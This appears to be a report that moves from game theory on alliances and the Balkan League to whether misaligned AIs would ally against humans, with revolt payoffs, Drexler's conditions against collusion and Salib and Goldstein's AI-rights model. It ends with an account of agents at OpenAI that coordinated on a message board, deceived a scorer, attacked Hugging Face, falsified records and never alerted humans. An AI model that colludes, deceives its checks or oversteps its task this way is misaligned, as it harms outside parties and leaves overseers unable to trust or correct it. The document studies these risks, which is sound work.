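When allies defeat a common enemy, they lose the threat that gave them a reason to cooperate. If the stronger ally can then take everything, the weaker one has helped remove the only player that kept the stronger one in check. An ally should therefore consider what will happen after the victory before it joins. The hold-up problem that Konrad surveys gives it a reason to fight less hard, but it may do better still by staying out or helping the enemy survive.

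The economist Gordon Tullock thought that a junta would tend to shrink to one man, as its members plotted against each other and the losers disappeared. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, who discuss this claim, published a model in 2008 that shows when the shrinking stops. Each member of a group has a fixed amount of power, and any subgroup with more than a set share of the total, such as one half, can expel the rest, who get nothing. Those who remain divide a prize, for example in proportion to their power, and each gets more when the group has less total power. The same rule then applies to the remaining group, with the threshold now a share of its smaller total. Promises are not binding, so members who have just expelled someone together can turn on each other next.

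### Self-enforcing coalitions

A coalition is self-enforcing, or safe from a split, if it contains no smaller self-enforcing group with enough power to expel the rest. Because this definition refers to itself, one applies it to the smallest groups first. A single player is always self-enforcing, because nobody is left to expel it. A pair is self-enforcing unless one member has more than the threshold share of the pair's power. A group of three is self-enforcing unless it contains a single player, or a self-enforcing pair, with enough power to expel the rest. The same test applies to larger groups.

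Suppose H has 5 units of power, A has 4 and B has 3, which makes 12 in total:

| Pair | Pair's share of all power | Stronger member's share of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| H and A | 75% | 56% (H) |
| H and B | 67% | 62.5% (H) |
| A and B | 58% | 57% (A) |

With a threshold of one half, any pair can expel the third player. But the stronger member of that pair would then have more than half of what was left, and could expel its partner. A should therefore refuse an invitation from H to help expel B, because A would be next, and B should refuse an invitation from A to expel H for the same reason. No player has more than half of the total alone, so all three stay together, even though none trusts the others.

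If B's power rises to 4, A and B together have 8 of the 13 units, which is enough to expel H, the strongest player. Neither could then expel the other, because that takes more than half of the pair's power and each has exactly half. A and B therefore expel H, and each gets half of the prize instead of 4/13 (31 percent).

This depends on A and B being exactly equal. If A has 4.01 units and B has 3.99, A would expel B once H was gone, so B refuses to join and H is safe again. A higher threshold makes the alliance less fragile. With a threshold of 60 percent, A and B could have 4.2 and 3.8 units and still expel H, because A would then have only 52.5 percent of the pair's power, too little to expel B. Each could also form a stable pair with H, but would get a smaller share of the prize because H is stronger.

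A higher threshold can also put a weak player in danger. Suppose H, A and B again have powers of 5, 4 and 3, but expelling a player now takes 60 percent of the total power. A and B can no longer expel H, because they have only 58 percent between them. H and B could expel A, but H would then have 62.5 percent of the remaining power and would expel B. If H and A expel B, H has only 56 percent of the remaining power, too little to expel A. H and A are therefore the only pair that can win and then stay together, so they expel B.

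The target can therefore be the weakest player rather than the strongest. At a threshold of one half, B was safe only because A had reason to fear H. The stricter rule removes that reason, so B loses its protection, even though the rule seems to make everyone harder to expel.

An alliance can also survive the defeat of a much stronger enemy. Suppose H, A and B, with their original powers of 5, 4 and 3, share a system with a fourth player, D, which has 10. The threshold is one half, so a group needs more than 11 of the 22 units. H, A and B have 12 together and can expel D. It is safe for them to attack because they know that expelling D will return them to the first case, where nobody can safely expel anyone. None of them can safely side with D, because D would hold more than half the power in any winning group that excluded at least one of them, and could then expel its partners. D is the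 only player to lose, although it has 45 percent of the power.

### When the assumptions fail

In these examples, the winners' power stays the same after a victory. In practice, they may take over the loser's resources, which can make a safe player unsafe. In the first case, H and A could expel B and divide its 3 units so that H got 1 and A got 2. Each would then have 6, so neither could expel the other, and B would lose the protection it had. The prospect of this transfer can also protect B. In the 60 percent case, the alliance between H and A lasts only if H gets no more than 2.2 of B's 3 units. With more, H would have over 60 percent of the total and could expel A. If A expects H to take more than 2.2 units, it should leave B alone.

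Uncertainty about strength can also encourage or prevent an alliance. Suppose H has 5 units, and A and B have about 4 each. One of the two is slightly stronger, but they will only find out which after H is gone. If they knew now, the weaker one would refuse to attack. Because they don't know, attacking gives each an even chance of ending up with the whole prize, for an average share of 50 percent, compared with about 31 percent if all three stay. Two players who care only about their average share would attack, but a player that cares mainly about survival would not, since it is safe now and would have a 50 percent chance of being expelled.

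In the 60 percent case, A's doubt about H's power protects B instead. Sharing the prize with H alone would raise A's part from 33 to 44 percent, but A may suspect that H is hiding enough power to expel it later. Joining H is therefore worthwhile only if A puts the chance of a later expulsion below about one in four.

The model also assumes that expelling a player destroys none of the prize. If fights destroy enough of it, nobody starts one. In the case with powers of 5, 4 and 4, A and B should leave H alone if removing it would destroy more than about 38 percent of the prize. The outcome also depends on which fights are destructive. In the first case, suppose that two players can remove a third at a loss of 10 percent of the prize, while a fight between H and A alone would destroy half of whatever was left. If H and A expel B, H gets 5/9 of the remaining 90 percent, or 50 percent of the original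 prize. H would have only 45 percent if it then expelled A too, so it has no reason to attack, and A can safely join H against B. H and A both gain, while B, which was safe when fights did no damage, gets nothing.

Binding agreements change the result most. In the first case, if A and B could make a binding promise not to attack each other later, they would expel H. A would get 57 percent of the prize and B 43 percent, more than either could get in a proportional split with H. H was safe only because its rivals couldn't trust each other. Two parties might make such a promise if each could read the other's code, though this is hard with neural networks.

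*Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption. In its model, a coalition that has signed an agreement acts as a single player, and a sharing rule fixes each member's share at signing. According to the paper, letting members renegotiate their shares would probably change its results on whether a coalition of everyone eventually forms. So even when agreements are binding, the outcome depends a good deal on whether they cover the division of the winnings as well as the fight.

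Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) study how authoritarian rulers share power when no court can enforce the deal. They argue that a ruler who promises a rival part of the spoils must also give up enough power that the ruler would be worse off breaking the deal, for example by strengthening a third party that can enforce it. Rulers find it hard to make this commitment credible where institutions are weak, but a deal can still hold if the rival has enough force of its own.

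In the first case, H could give A 0.5 units of power before they attack B, with no way to take it back. Each would then have 4.5 units, and they could expel B without fearing each other. Although H would have given up power, its share of the prize would rise from 42 to 50 percent, and A's would rise from 33 to 50 percent.

### Experiments on dividing the prize

In *Brothers in arms*, the contest experiment described earlier, two allies fought a single opponent for 450 points, and in one version they then had to fight each other for the prize. Ke and colleagues also had pairs of strangers fight over the same prize, to test whether having fought on the same side makes people gentler with each other.

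The answer changed between the 2010 working paper and the version published in 2013. The spending figures for allies in the previous section come from the working paper. For the published results, the table draws on the abstract by Ke and colleagues and on the Max Planck Society's *Once the conflict is over* (2012):

| | Working paper, 2010 | Published version, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of the two allies together, if they will split the prize | About the same as the opponent's | About half of the opponent's |
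| Effect of expecting a fight over the prize | No significant effect on the allies' effort | The allies try less hard |
| Former allies compared with strangers | No significant difference | Former allies fight harder |

In the first contest, the published results are much closer to what selfish players would do. Theory also predicts that the allies together spend half as much as their opponent in that contest. The published results should carry more weight than the working paper's, but the findings changed so much between versions that they need to be replicated before anyone relies on them heavily. Neither version found that former allies went easier on each other in the second contest.

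The working paper contains some evidence of restraint. In a questionnaire, 37.5 percent of former allies said they had tried to keep spending low so that both would earn more, compared with 17 percent of strangers. But former allies spent only slightly less than strangers did. In the last six rounds, they together spent 76 percent of the prize's value fighting over it, compared with 80 percent for strangers. In theory, selfish players would spend 50 percent.

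This makes an internal fight worse for the allies than theory predicts. At 76 percent, the two keep only 108 of the 450 points, an average of 54 each. Splitting the prize evenly would have given them 225 each.

In the first six rounds, players also spent more against a former partner who had put more than the average into the fight against the common enemy. Ke and colleagues suggest that players took their partner's effort as a sign of how hard the partner would fight them next. An ally may therefore have a reason to hold back besides free-riding, since a strong effort can lead its partner to expect a harder fight and spend more against it afterwards.

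In that experiment, the rules decided whether allies fought over the prize. *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) reports an experiment in which the allies chose. The previous section mentioned the 2015 version of this study. After a victory, each ally voted to split the 450 points equally or to fight for all of them. If the votes differed, there was a 90 percent chance of a fight. In theory, an equal split is worth twice as much to each ally as a fight, so selfish players should always vote to split.

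Unequal shares led to more fights because disadvantaged players started them even when fighting lowered their expected earnings. They may have objected to the unfairness or wanted to win. Fights were also more likely, and fiercer, when one ally had contributed much more than the other to the joint victory.

The Max Planck Society recommends that allies agree on the division before they fight. Ke and colleagues' experiment suggests that stating good intentions is not enough to prevent a fight over the prize. In one version, the allies had to declare publicly, before facing the enemy, whether they meant to split the prize peacefully. Most said they did, but the declarations did not make fights less likely. There was no penalty for breaking a declaration, so a player who planned to fight had no reason to admit it.

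These players could lose only money, and they knew the experiment would soon end. A real ally that might be eliminated has more reason to avoid a fight, but also more reason to strike first.

### The Balkan League

In 1912, Bulgaria, Greece, Montenegro and Serbia all wanted territory that belonged to the Ottoman Empire. Hall (2014) explains in *Balkan Wars 1912-1913* that their competing claims, especially to Macedonia, had kept them from cooperating. That changed after the Young Turks took power in 1908 and threatened to revive the empire. With Russia's help, Bulgaria and Serbia formed an alliance in March 1912. Their agreement included a plan for Macedonia and provided for Russian mediation. Both countries then made separate agreements with Greece and Montenegro, but Greece never agreed to any division of Macedonia.

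The alliance, the Balkan League, went to war in October and won quickly. By the preliminary peace treaty of 30 May 1913, the Ottomans had lost all their European territory except a narrow strip of eastern Thrace. On the night of 29 June, Bulgarian soldiers attacked Greek and Serbian positions in Macedonia, and the former allies were soon in a full-scale war with each other.

While the Bulgarians were fighting the main Ottoman forces in Thrace, Serbia occupied most of Macedonia. Austria-Hungary then prevented Serbia from gaining a port on the Adriatic, so Serbia wanted to keep more of Macedonia as compensation. Bulgaria had done much of the hardest fighting and still expected the territory. This resembles the experiments, in which unequal contributions and unequal shares both made allies more likely to fight each other.

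The allies also lacked an effective enforcer. Bulgaria and Serbia had planned the division in advance, as the Max Planck Society recommends, but Hall describes Russia's attempts to mediate between them as "feeble and fruitless". Serbia already held the land, and Russia did not impose serious enough consequences on either side for rejecting a settlement.

Bulgaria's attack failed. Greece and Serbia drove its army back to the pre-war frontier, and then Romania and the Ottomans invaded. Bulgaria lost most of Macedonia to Greece and Serbia, southern Dobrudzha to Romania, and Adrianople to the Ottomans, from whom it had captured the city only in March.

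In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, an expelled player can never return, but the defeated Ottomans still had an army and could take advantage of their enemies' quarrel. This should have given the allies a reason to stay united, but they fought each other anyway. The war also doesn't fit the model's assumption that players correctly foresee the result, since Bulgaria started a fight that left it much worse off.

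One war can't show how often alliances break up, especially a war chosen as an example because its alliance broke up. The partnership between the Soviet Union and the Western powers collapsed soon after they defeated Germany in 1945, but Britain and the United States remained allies. The Soviet Union became their new common enemy, so their alliance isn't clear evidence that alliances can last without a shared threat.

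## The case for and against rival AIs allying against humans

An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that differ from those its developers or users intended. Developers who can't tell which of their AIs are misaligned could have several of them check one another's work and reward any that report a problem. Two misaligned AIs would probably have different goals, so each might seem to have no more reason to side with the other than with humans. Critics of this plan expect the AIs to ally against humans anyway. Both sides are arguing about hypothetical AIs that have lasting goals of their own and are at least roughly as capable as people.

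### Why they might ally

AIs with different goals can still gain by allying against humans. Suppose A and B each want control of the world's computers, and humans are about to shut both of them down. Each values control at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If they overthrow the humans and then toss a coin for the computers, each can expect 0.5, compared with 0 if they do nothing. But if each disliked the other's control as much as it valued its own, losing the toss would be worth −1. The toss would then be worth 0 on average, the same as shutdown, and they would have no reason to ally. This would require their goals to be exact opposites, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

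Leaving humans out also means splitting the compute fewer ways. If AIs A and B and humans divide 90 units of compute equally, each gets 30, but if two of them can take everything and split it equally, each gets 45. However, this only explains why an alliance would be small, not why it would exclude humans, because A could get the same 45 by siding with humans against B.

People who expect the AIs to exclude humans rather than each other usually argue that two AIs could exchange thousands of offers in the time a government takes to consider one. Suppose two rival empires want a small community's land, and the community offers to help one of them trap the other. Before that empire replies, its diplomats meet the rival's several times on other business. They hint at the offer to gain an advantage, and the rival guesses the rest and proposes better terms than the community could. The empires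 then divide the land, even though they dislike each other more than they dislike the community. On this view, humans would be in the community's position because they would miss most of the negotiations.

Negotiating quickly helps AIs reach a deal, but it doesn't give them a reason to keep it. Supporters of the argument therefore add that very capable AIs could check each other's goals, or build the kind of joint successor described earlier. Humans who can't verify an AI's goals couldn't safely join such an agreement. An AI that had worked out how to verify goals could teach them, but it would then have to share the gains with one more party.

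Some people go further and argue that such AIs could ally without communicating. They expect AIs to reason more alike as they get better at reasoning, so each could predict the others by examining its own thinking. But good reasoners with different goals can still make opposing choices, as chess masters do when they play each other. The argument also works only if the AIs follow something like evidential decision theory rather than causal decision theory.

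### Why they might not

Colonial history also provides evidence against the argument. Colonial powers often fought one another over territory, and local groups took sides. Some critics say the choice of ally helps explain why the Cherokee fared better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock. Even so, the United States forced most of the Cherokee off their land in the 1830s. Rivalry between stronger powers may give a weaker group some time and a choice of allies, but it doesn't guarantee that the group will keep what it has.

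Another reply is that some of the AIs would probably be partly aligned with humans. Suppose two AIs both want to keep humans alive, but one wants to remove their capacity for pleasure and the other wants to greatly increase it. They could compromise by keeping humans alive and leaving that capacity unchanged. Partly aligned AIs might form a coalition around some shared concern for humans, while the rest would share only a temporary interest in winning.

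This depends on the AIs having different faults. If developers train them in similar ways, they may all be misaligned in the same way, and a compromise between them wouldn't correct that. Supporters of the reply compare the two coalitions to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. But the Soviet Union, which did much of the fighting on the Allied side, was not a democracy and had a pact with Germany until Germany attacked it. A coalition of partly aligned AIs might also keep humans safe without leaving humans in charge.

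Some AIs would have little to bargain with. An AI that reviews a hospital treatment plan, loses all memory of it, and then checks the design of a building can't promise a future favour or remember a past one. It may not know who sent the request or whether anyone is watching. This is a good argument about AIs used this way, but an agent that works on a project for days needs a record of what it has done. An agent that can keep and act on more of its history can offer more to a potential ally.

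### Many different systems

Eric Drexler, who writes about AI and nanotechnology, asks in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for a very selfish and capable AI. He first set out his answer in a technical report, and repeated it in 2022. Drexler's argument concerns AIs that answer questions, including questions about whether other AIs' answers are honest. He lists six conditions:

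| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| **Number** | there are few AIs | there are many |
| **Effect of one refusal** | the others can carry on | the plan fails |
| **Similarity** | they share a history and goals | their histories differ and their goals conflict |
| **Communication** | any two can exchange messages | messages pass through a few narrow channels |
| **Repetition** | they decide repeatedly and see what the others do | each decides once and sees little |
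| **Shared knowledge** | they all know the facts above | they know little about their situation |

Drexler thinks developers would often have practical reasons to choose the conditions on the right. Several different AIs are more likely to find a good answer than several copies of one, and a critic with a different background is more likely to notice a mistake. Limiting what each AI can see also makes a system easier to test.

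The first three conditions interact. Suppose 20 AIs could deceive their operators only if none of them discloses the plan, and each has a 2 percent chance of disclosing it. If these chances are independent, each AI faces a 32 percent chance that at least one of the other 19 will disclose it. If the others are copies that all make the same choice, the chance is only 2 percent. If the plan doesn't need every AI, having more AIs may even help the plotters by giving them more potential recruits. Authoritarian rulers often keep their inner circles small to limit the number of people a plotter could recruit.

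An operator could easily lose these protections. If one developer's model is much better than the rest, using a variety of models means accepting worse work. Models from different developers may also know many of the same things because they learned from much of the same text. Agents that do business over the internet can find ways to contact each other, and a capable AI might hide a message in an ordinary-looking sentence or piece of code. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, agents that couldn't talk to each other still matched prices by watching a public list.

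Drexler argues against the claim that very capable AIs will always collude, and one workable arrangement in which they don't is enough to refute it. He doesn't claim that every group of AIs will fail to collude. His argument is less reassuring about agents that share machines, because operators often run many copies of the same model, let them exchange messages and keep them working together for a long time.

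### Humans as suppliers

Humans supply what AIs run on, as well as being a possible enemy or source of spoils. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that AIs need computing power to pursue any goal and that humans currently own all the computers. People also make the chips, run the power stations and repair the data centres.

If humans only owned the computers, AIs that could run them just as well would gain by taking them, as in the earlier example of an agent that seizes its partner's processors. But if humans also do work that AIs can't easily replace, AIs would lose that work in a war. Humans facing defeat could also destroy the data centres, which would leave the winners with less compute.

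Human work could be useful even to an AI that is better at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose an AI would need 2 GPU-hours to repair a server by controlling a robot. It could spend that time on its own goal instead, such as finding new prime numbers, which it values at 100 per GPU-hour. Doing the repair would therefore mean giving up 200. A person is slower at repairs but will do this one in exchange for a drug design that takes the AI half a GPU-hour, worth 50. The AI gains 150 by hiring the person.

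However, this works only if keeping the person alive doesn't use up whatever the AI is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy. Suppose the AI has plenty of chips but little electricity. If the repair takes the AI 2 kWh and supporting a person for long enough to do it takes 5 kWh, the AI should do the repair itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI in this position would have reason to seize the world's power supply and let people die. They suggest that a powerful AI might instead build new energy sources until chips were the main limit again, but it might still prefer to take the existing power stations while it built new ones.

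Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is also fairly optimistic, using a simple model to argue that, under surprisingly weak conditions, even a misaligned superintelligence bent on acquiring resources would not take everything from humans. The argument draws partly on the old idea that a ruler who takes a share of everything people produce has reason to let them produce more. It also draws on competition between governments, which treat people better when those people can leave.

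Competition of this kind would give rival AIs a reason not to ally. If A and B both want human workers, each can attract them by offering better terms than the other. An agreement to exploit humans would then resemble a price-fixing cartel, in which each member can gain by undercutting the others. But this protects humans only while the AIs need their work and the humans are free to choose which AI to work for.

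### A prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs

Salib and Goldstein use game theory to ask how the law affects the risk of war between humans and misaligned AIs. Under current law, AIs are property, so an owner can delete or retrain an AI, and has good reason to do so if a better one is available. For example, an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The AI has an equally good reason to resist. It may also expect governments to help the owner, so it has reason to see humans in general as its opponent. Two rival AIs in this position would face the same threat, even if they had nothing else in common.

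The model has two players, humans and AIs, and each can attack the other or leave it alone. Humans attack by shutting AIs down, retraining them or taking complete control of them. AIs attack by doing anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals. The numbers are only illustrative (humans' payoff comes first in each cell):

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
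| **Humans attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get payoffs of 1000 each, although peace would give them 3000 each. The model is intended for AIs of moderate power, because humans can control weaker ones, and much stronger ones might have nothing to fear or gain from humans.

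Humans and AIs can't prevent a war by signing a contract not to attack, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it. Threatening AIs with punishment doesn't deter them either, since they already expect humans to shut them down.

A law against deleting AIs might help, but not reliably. Suppose humans can still make AIs work for them, but the law protects AIs enough that an obedient one gets 1500 and humans get 3500. AIs then do better by obeying than by fighting back, which would give them 1000, and humans do better than the 3000 they would get by leaving AIs alone. This fails if a one-sided attack yields only 3999 instead of 5000. Humans would have to give up more than 1000 to stop AIs from fighting back, leaving themselves less than 2999. They would then do better to leave obedient AIs alone, but AIs that humans leave alone do better by attacking.

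Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make enforceable contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for computing time and go to court if the other side didn't provide it. In their model, each side gains 3 from every completed trade. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking. Trade can be worth this much because it creates new value, whereas a law against deletion only transfers value from humans to AIs.

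### Would trade keep the peace?

Trade removes the prisoner's dilemma but turns it into a stag hunt, in which each side should still attack if it expects the other to. As Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, peace therefore depends on each side expecting the other to keep trading. How much doubt it can survive depends on the total value of trade. The table uses their payoffs for an attack:

| Value of lasting trade to each side | Attacking is better if the chance that the other side attacks is above |
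|---|---|
| 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% |
| 20,000 | 94% |

The 1,667 trades are therefore only just enough to make peace possible. Peace is robust only if trade is worth far more than a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein expect it would be, because they think the two sides could keep trading for a very long time.

Their model ignores discounting, and they say that including it would generally just mean that more trades are needed. This is true only if the players are patient enough. If each trade counts for 0.999 times as much as the one before, an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth 3000 in total, less than the 5000 needed. The result depends on how much trade takes place in a given time. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, trade has to be worth more than 500 a year to each side, which takes about 167 trades a year.

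The model also assumes that the reward for attacking stays at 5000, however rich the two sides become. If humans saved what they earned from trade, AIs could gain more by attacking them later. As with the earlier exchange of memory and processor time, trade may not prevent an attack if both sides know when it will end.

The model also treats all AIs as one player. Salib and Goldstein argue that this may be realistic for copies that have identical goals and can coordinate. But the model can't show whether rival AIs would ally, because cooperation among AIs is one of its assumptions.

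Rights to own property and make contracts could discourage AIs from allying against humans, because an AI with assets and customers has something to lose by joining a revolt. But AIs could also use their earnings to buy weapons or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein would therefore make these rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to become more dangerous. They would also deny AIs a right to copy themselves, since many copies that coordinated easily could make an attack worthwhile again.

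AI companies may be hard to persuade, because each would have to let an AI it had built at great expense keep some of its earnings. The company alone would bear that loss, while everyone would benefit from a lower risk of war. Most of the evidence on whether trade prevents conflict is about people and countries, not AIs. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as found the opposite.

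### One AI's decision

Suppose two AIs, A and B, are each deciding whether to join a revolt against humans. The world has 100 units of resources. Under peace, A and B get 20 each and humans get the other 60. A revolt has an even chance of success, and the AIs get nothing if it fails. If it succeeds, they win all 100 units, which they have agreed to split equally. If one breaks that agreement, they fight, which destroys half the resources and leaves each with 25 on average.

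Say A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the agreement will hold. The revolt is then worth

0.5 × (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 25) = 22.5

This is better than peace. If the chance is only 40 percent, the revolt is worth 17.5, so A should refuse. The table also shows what happens if humans raise each AI's share under peace to 25:

| Chance that the agreement holds | Value of revolt | Better choice if peace gives 20 | Better choice if peace gives 25 |
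|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22.5 | Revolt | Peace |
| 60% | 20 | Equally good | Peace |
| 40% | 17.5 | Peace | Peace |

If each AI gets 25 units under peace, neither can gain by revolting, because a revolt would be worth only 25 units to each even if their agreement were perfectly reliable. Humans would then have 50 units instead of 60. In a revolt, they would have an even chance of keeping all 100, minus whatever the fighting destroyed and any future work from the AIs. They should therefore prefer the concession if they think a revolt is otherwise certain. If the AIs already distrust each other enough, humans would be giving up 10 units to prevent a revolt that wouldn't have happened anyway.

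The 20 units may be an average. A might get 40 if its owner kept it running, but expect a 50 percent chance that the owner will replace it and leave it with nothing. Reducing that chance to 37.5 percent would also raise the value of peace to 25. A believable promise not to delete AIs could therefore be as useful as giving them more resources.

Whether an agreement between two AIs to ally against humans holds depends partly on what each could do to the other after they win. The theory of self-enforcing coalitions shows that an AI should be wary of an ally that would then be strong enough to remove it. Assadi makes a similar argument, reported on the website RNWY, that AIs that had robbed humans together would each have to worry about being robbed next. Assadi adds that even an AI that wanted only paperclips might get more of them by working, investing its earnings and buying them than by joining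 a risky revolution.

### Paying an AI to disclose a plot

Humans could reward any AI that discloses another's plans, instead of improving peace for every AI. In the example where the revolt is worth 22.5 and peace is worth 20, A does better by disclosing the plot than by joining it if the reward is more than 2.5. B might respond by promising A a larger share. B also gains 2.5 on average from the revolt, so it could promise A up to that much extra, and humans would then have to offer more than 5. They could take this from the 20 units that B would no longer receive.

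The offer can work even if nobody claims the reward, because it makes the AIs trust each other less. If A thinks B is more than about 11 percent likely to reveal the plot, the revolt is worth less than 20 to A, so A should stay out.

A reward is much less effective if AIs don't trust humans to give it. Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that humans will break their promise and shut it down for having taken part. Disclosure is then worth half the sum of 20 and the reward, so the reward must be more than 25, ten times as much as before, for disclosure to beat joining the revolt. Under the legal arrangements that Salib and Goldstein describe, an AI's owner could break such a promise without penalty. Enforceable contracts would therefore let humans offer smaller rewards, as well as making trade possible.

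The reward also has to grow with what the AIs could win. If a successful revolt won 1,000 units and the other assumptions stayed the same, it would be worth 225 to each AI. A would then want a reward of more than 205, even before B made a better offer. People who doubt that rewards would work often imagine even larger prizes, such as control of the whole galaxy. Humans could promise an AI a share of that future, but the AI would have to believe they would still honour the promise long afterwards.

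Rewards for reporting plots can also lead an AI to invent a plot, or to start one so that it can report it. Humans would have to reward only the reports they could check, so reports of the most sophisticated plots might go unrewarded. And if humans use one AI to look for hidden messages between others, the others might use those messages to offer it better terms than the humans do.

### What nobody knows

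The numbers in this example are invented, and there is no good way to estimate the real ones. Nobody knows how likely a revolt is to succeed, and an AI might not know either. The chance that an agreement between AIs would hold depends on whether they can verify each other's goals, which no current method allows. The value of peace depends on what the AIs want and how people will treat them, and both could change from one model to the next.

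The calculation also assumes that an AI values 50 units twice as much as 25. If its satisfaction instead rises with the square root of what it gets, peace with 20 units is worth about 4.5 to it and a revolt only about 3.5, even if the agreement is certain to hold, so it would choose peace. But an AI might care only about a goal that requires at least 50 units. Peace would then be worthless to it, and it would revolt even if the chance of success were small.

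An AI that values human welfare has different payoffs from those in the example, which count only what the AI gets for itself. If it cares enough about people, a successful revolt is worse for it than peace, so it would refuse to join even if it fully trusted the other AIs and was certain to win. It might also disclose the plot without a reward.

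## What AI agents have done when they could side with one another

The arguments above concern AIs that nobody has built yet, but today's agents have already had chances to help one another against the wishes of the people running them. The best-documented case happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

### A message board for isolated agents

OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a specific weakness. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were accidentally impossible.

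*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from the agents' messages and transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that an agent with an impossible task had noticed others using the same software repository and left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

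The agents soon found a shortcut to the answers, but believed an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for using it. Hundreds of them therefore worked together on ways to deceive the scorer. On 11 July, this led them to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, hoping to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part, including over 90 percent of those active on the board at the time. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the scorer didn't read transcripts at all, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

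The agent that started the board later gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. This appears to be the handover to a successor described earlier. The newcomer became the board's main organiser and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had taken on work that originated with the newcomer.

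### Giving up a task for the group

Some experiments could help the other agents only if the agent running them risked failing its own task. For example, an agent could arrange for information about the scorer to reach the board after the agent submitted its answer. The agent would have stopped running by then, so the information couldn't help it, and a mistake could make it fail.

The organisers sent recruiters to find volunteers, usually among agents with little budget left. Such agents have less to lose, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 5 percent chance of passing its task. Running an experiment would end its run but raise the chances of 200 other agents by 1 percentage point each. On average, the group would gain two successes and lose 0.05. An agent that cares only about its own task should refuse. It should agree if it values each of the other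 agents' successes at least one fortieth as much as its own. If it had a 50 percent chance of passing, it would have to value them at least one quarter as much.

Many volunteers had already seen their answers through the shortcut and thought this had ruined their chances. One with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run but gave in when others urged it to, reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". The scorer didn't make the check they feared, so some of these agents probably gave up runs that could have passed.

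Other agents were less willing. One promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. It apparently went ahead after another agent told it that the result would save hundreds of others. The agent that had first proposed sending information about the scorer also prepared such an experiment, but removed it minutes before submitting because the experiment might have made the agent's own task fail.

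### Reasons, quarrels and limits

To find out why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to a task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
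| To see what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents, or returning a favour | 21 |

Most agents therefore had a reason of their own to take part. But many also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of the free-riding that, in theory, weakens alliances. Free-riding may have been less tempting because sharing a discovery on the board took little effort. The agents also had no spoils to fight over, because a trick that fooled the scorer would work for everyone and one agent's success took nothing from the others. So none had to worry about what a stronger partner would do after they won.

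The agents still got in one another's way. They invented rules for managing shared systems, such as placing a "hold" on a change or vetoing it, but didn't always follow them. One agent announced a risky step and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. Another found that someone had overwritten its files despite its hold, and suspected a reckless or malicious agent. After one agent impersonated another by mistake, at least 19 began using digital signatures to prove who they were, though at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

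The agents usually knew that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds but continued, noting that its task was impossible and that its peers were attacking too.

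In all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting humans or reporting the activity elsewhere, and none did so. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. This weakens the case for paying AIs to disclose a plot, since a reward can't influence an agent that never thinks of reporting. Telling agents how to report might help more than raising the reward, though Wijk and colleagues didn't test this.

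Nearly all the agents in the incident had the same kind of task, and about 95 percent of them ran on one experimental OpenAI model, with most of the rest on another, GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident was therefore not an alliance of rivals, and it wasn't a campaign against people either. The agents often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks but very rarely about hiding from humans. They seriously harmed a company run by people, but apparently did so to pass a test.

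These conclusions have several weaknesses. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to do most of the reading. They warn that the model made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled them on purpose. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. The investigators also couldn't run the main model themselves.

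OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators. Almost all the transcripts came from agents that had used the board, so it is unclear how many of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched would have joined if all of them had found it.

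### Protecting another model

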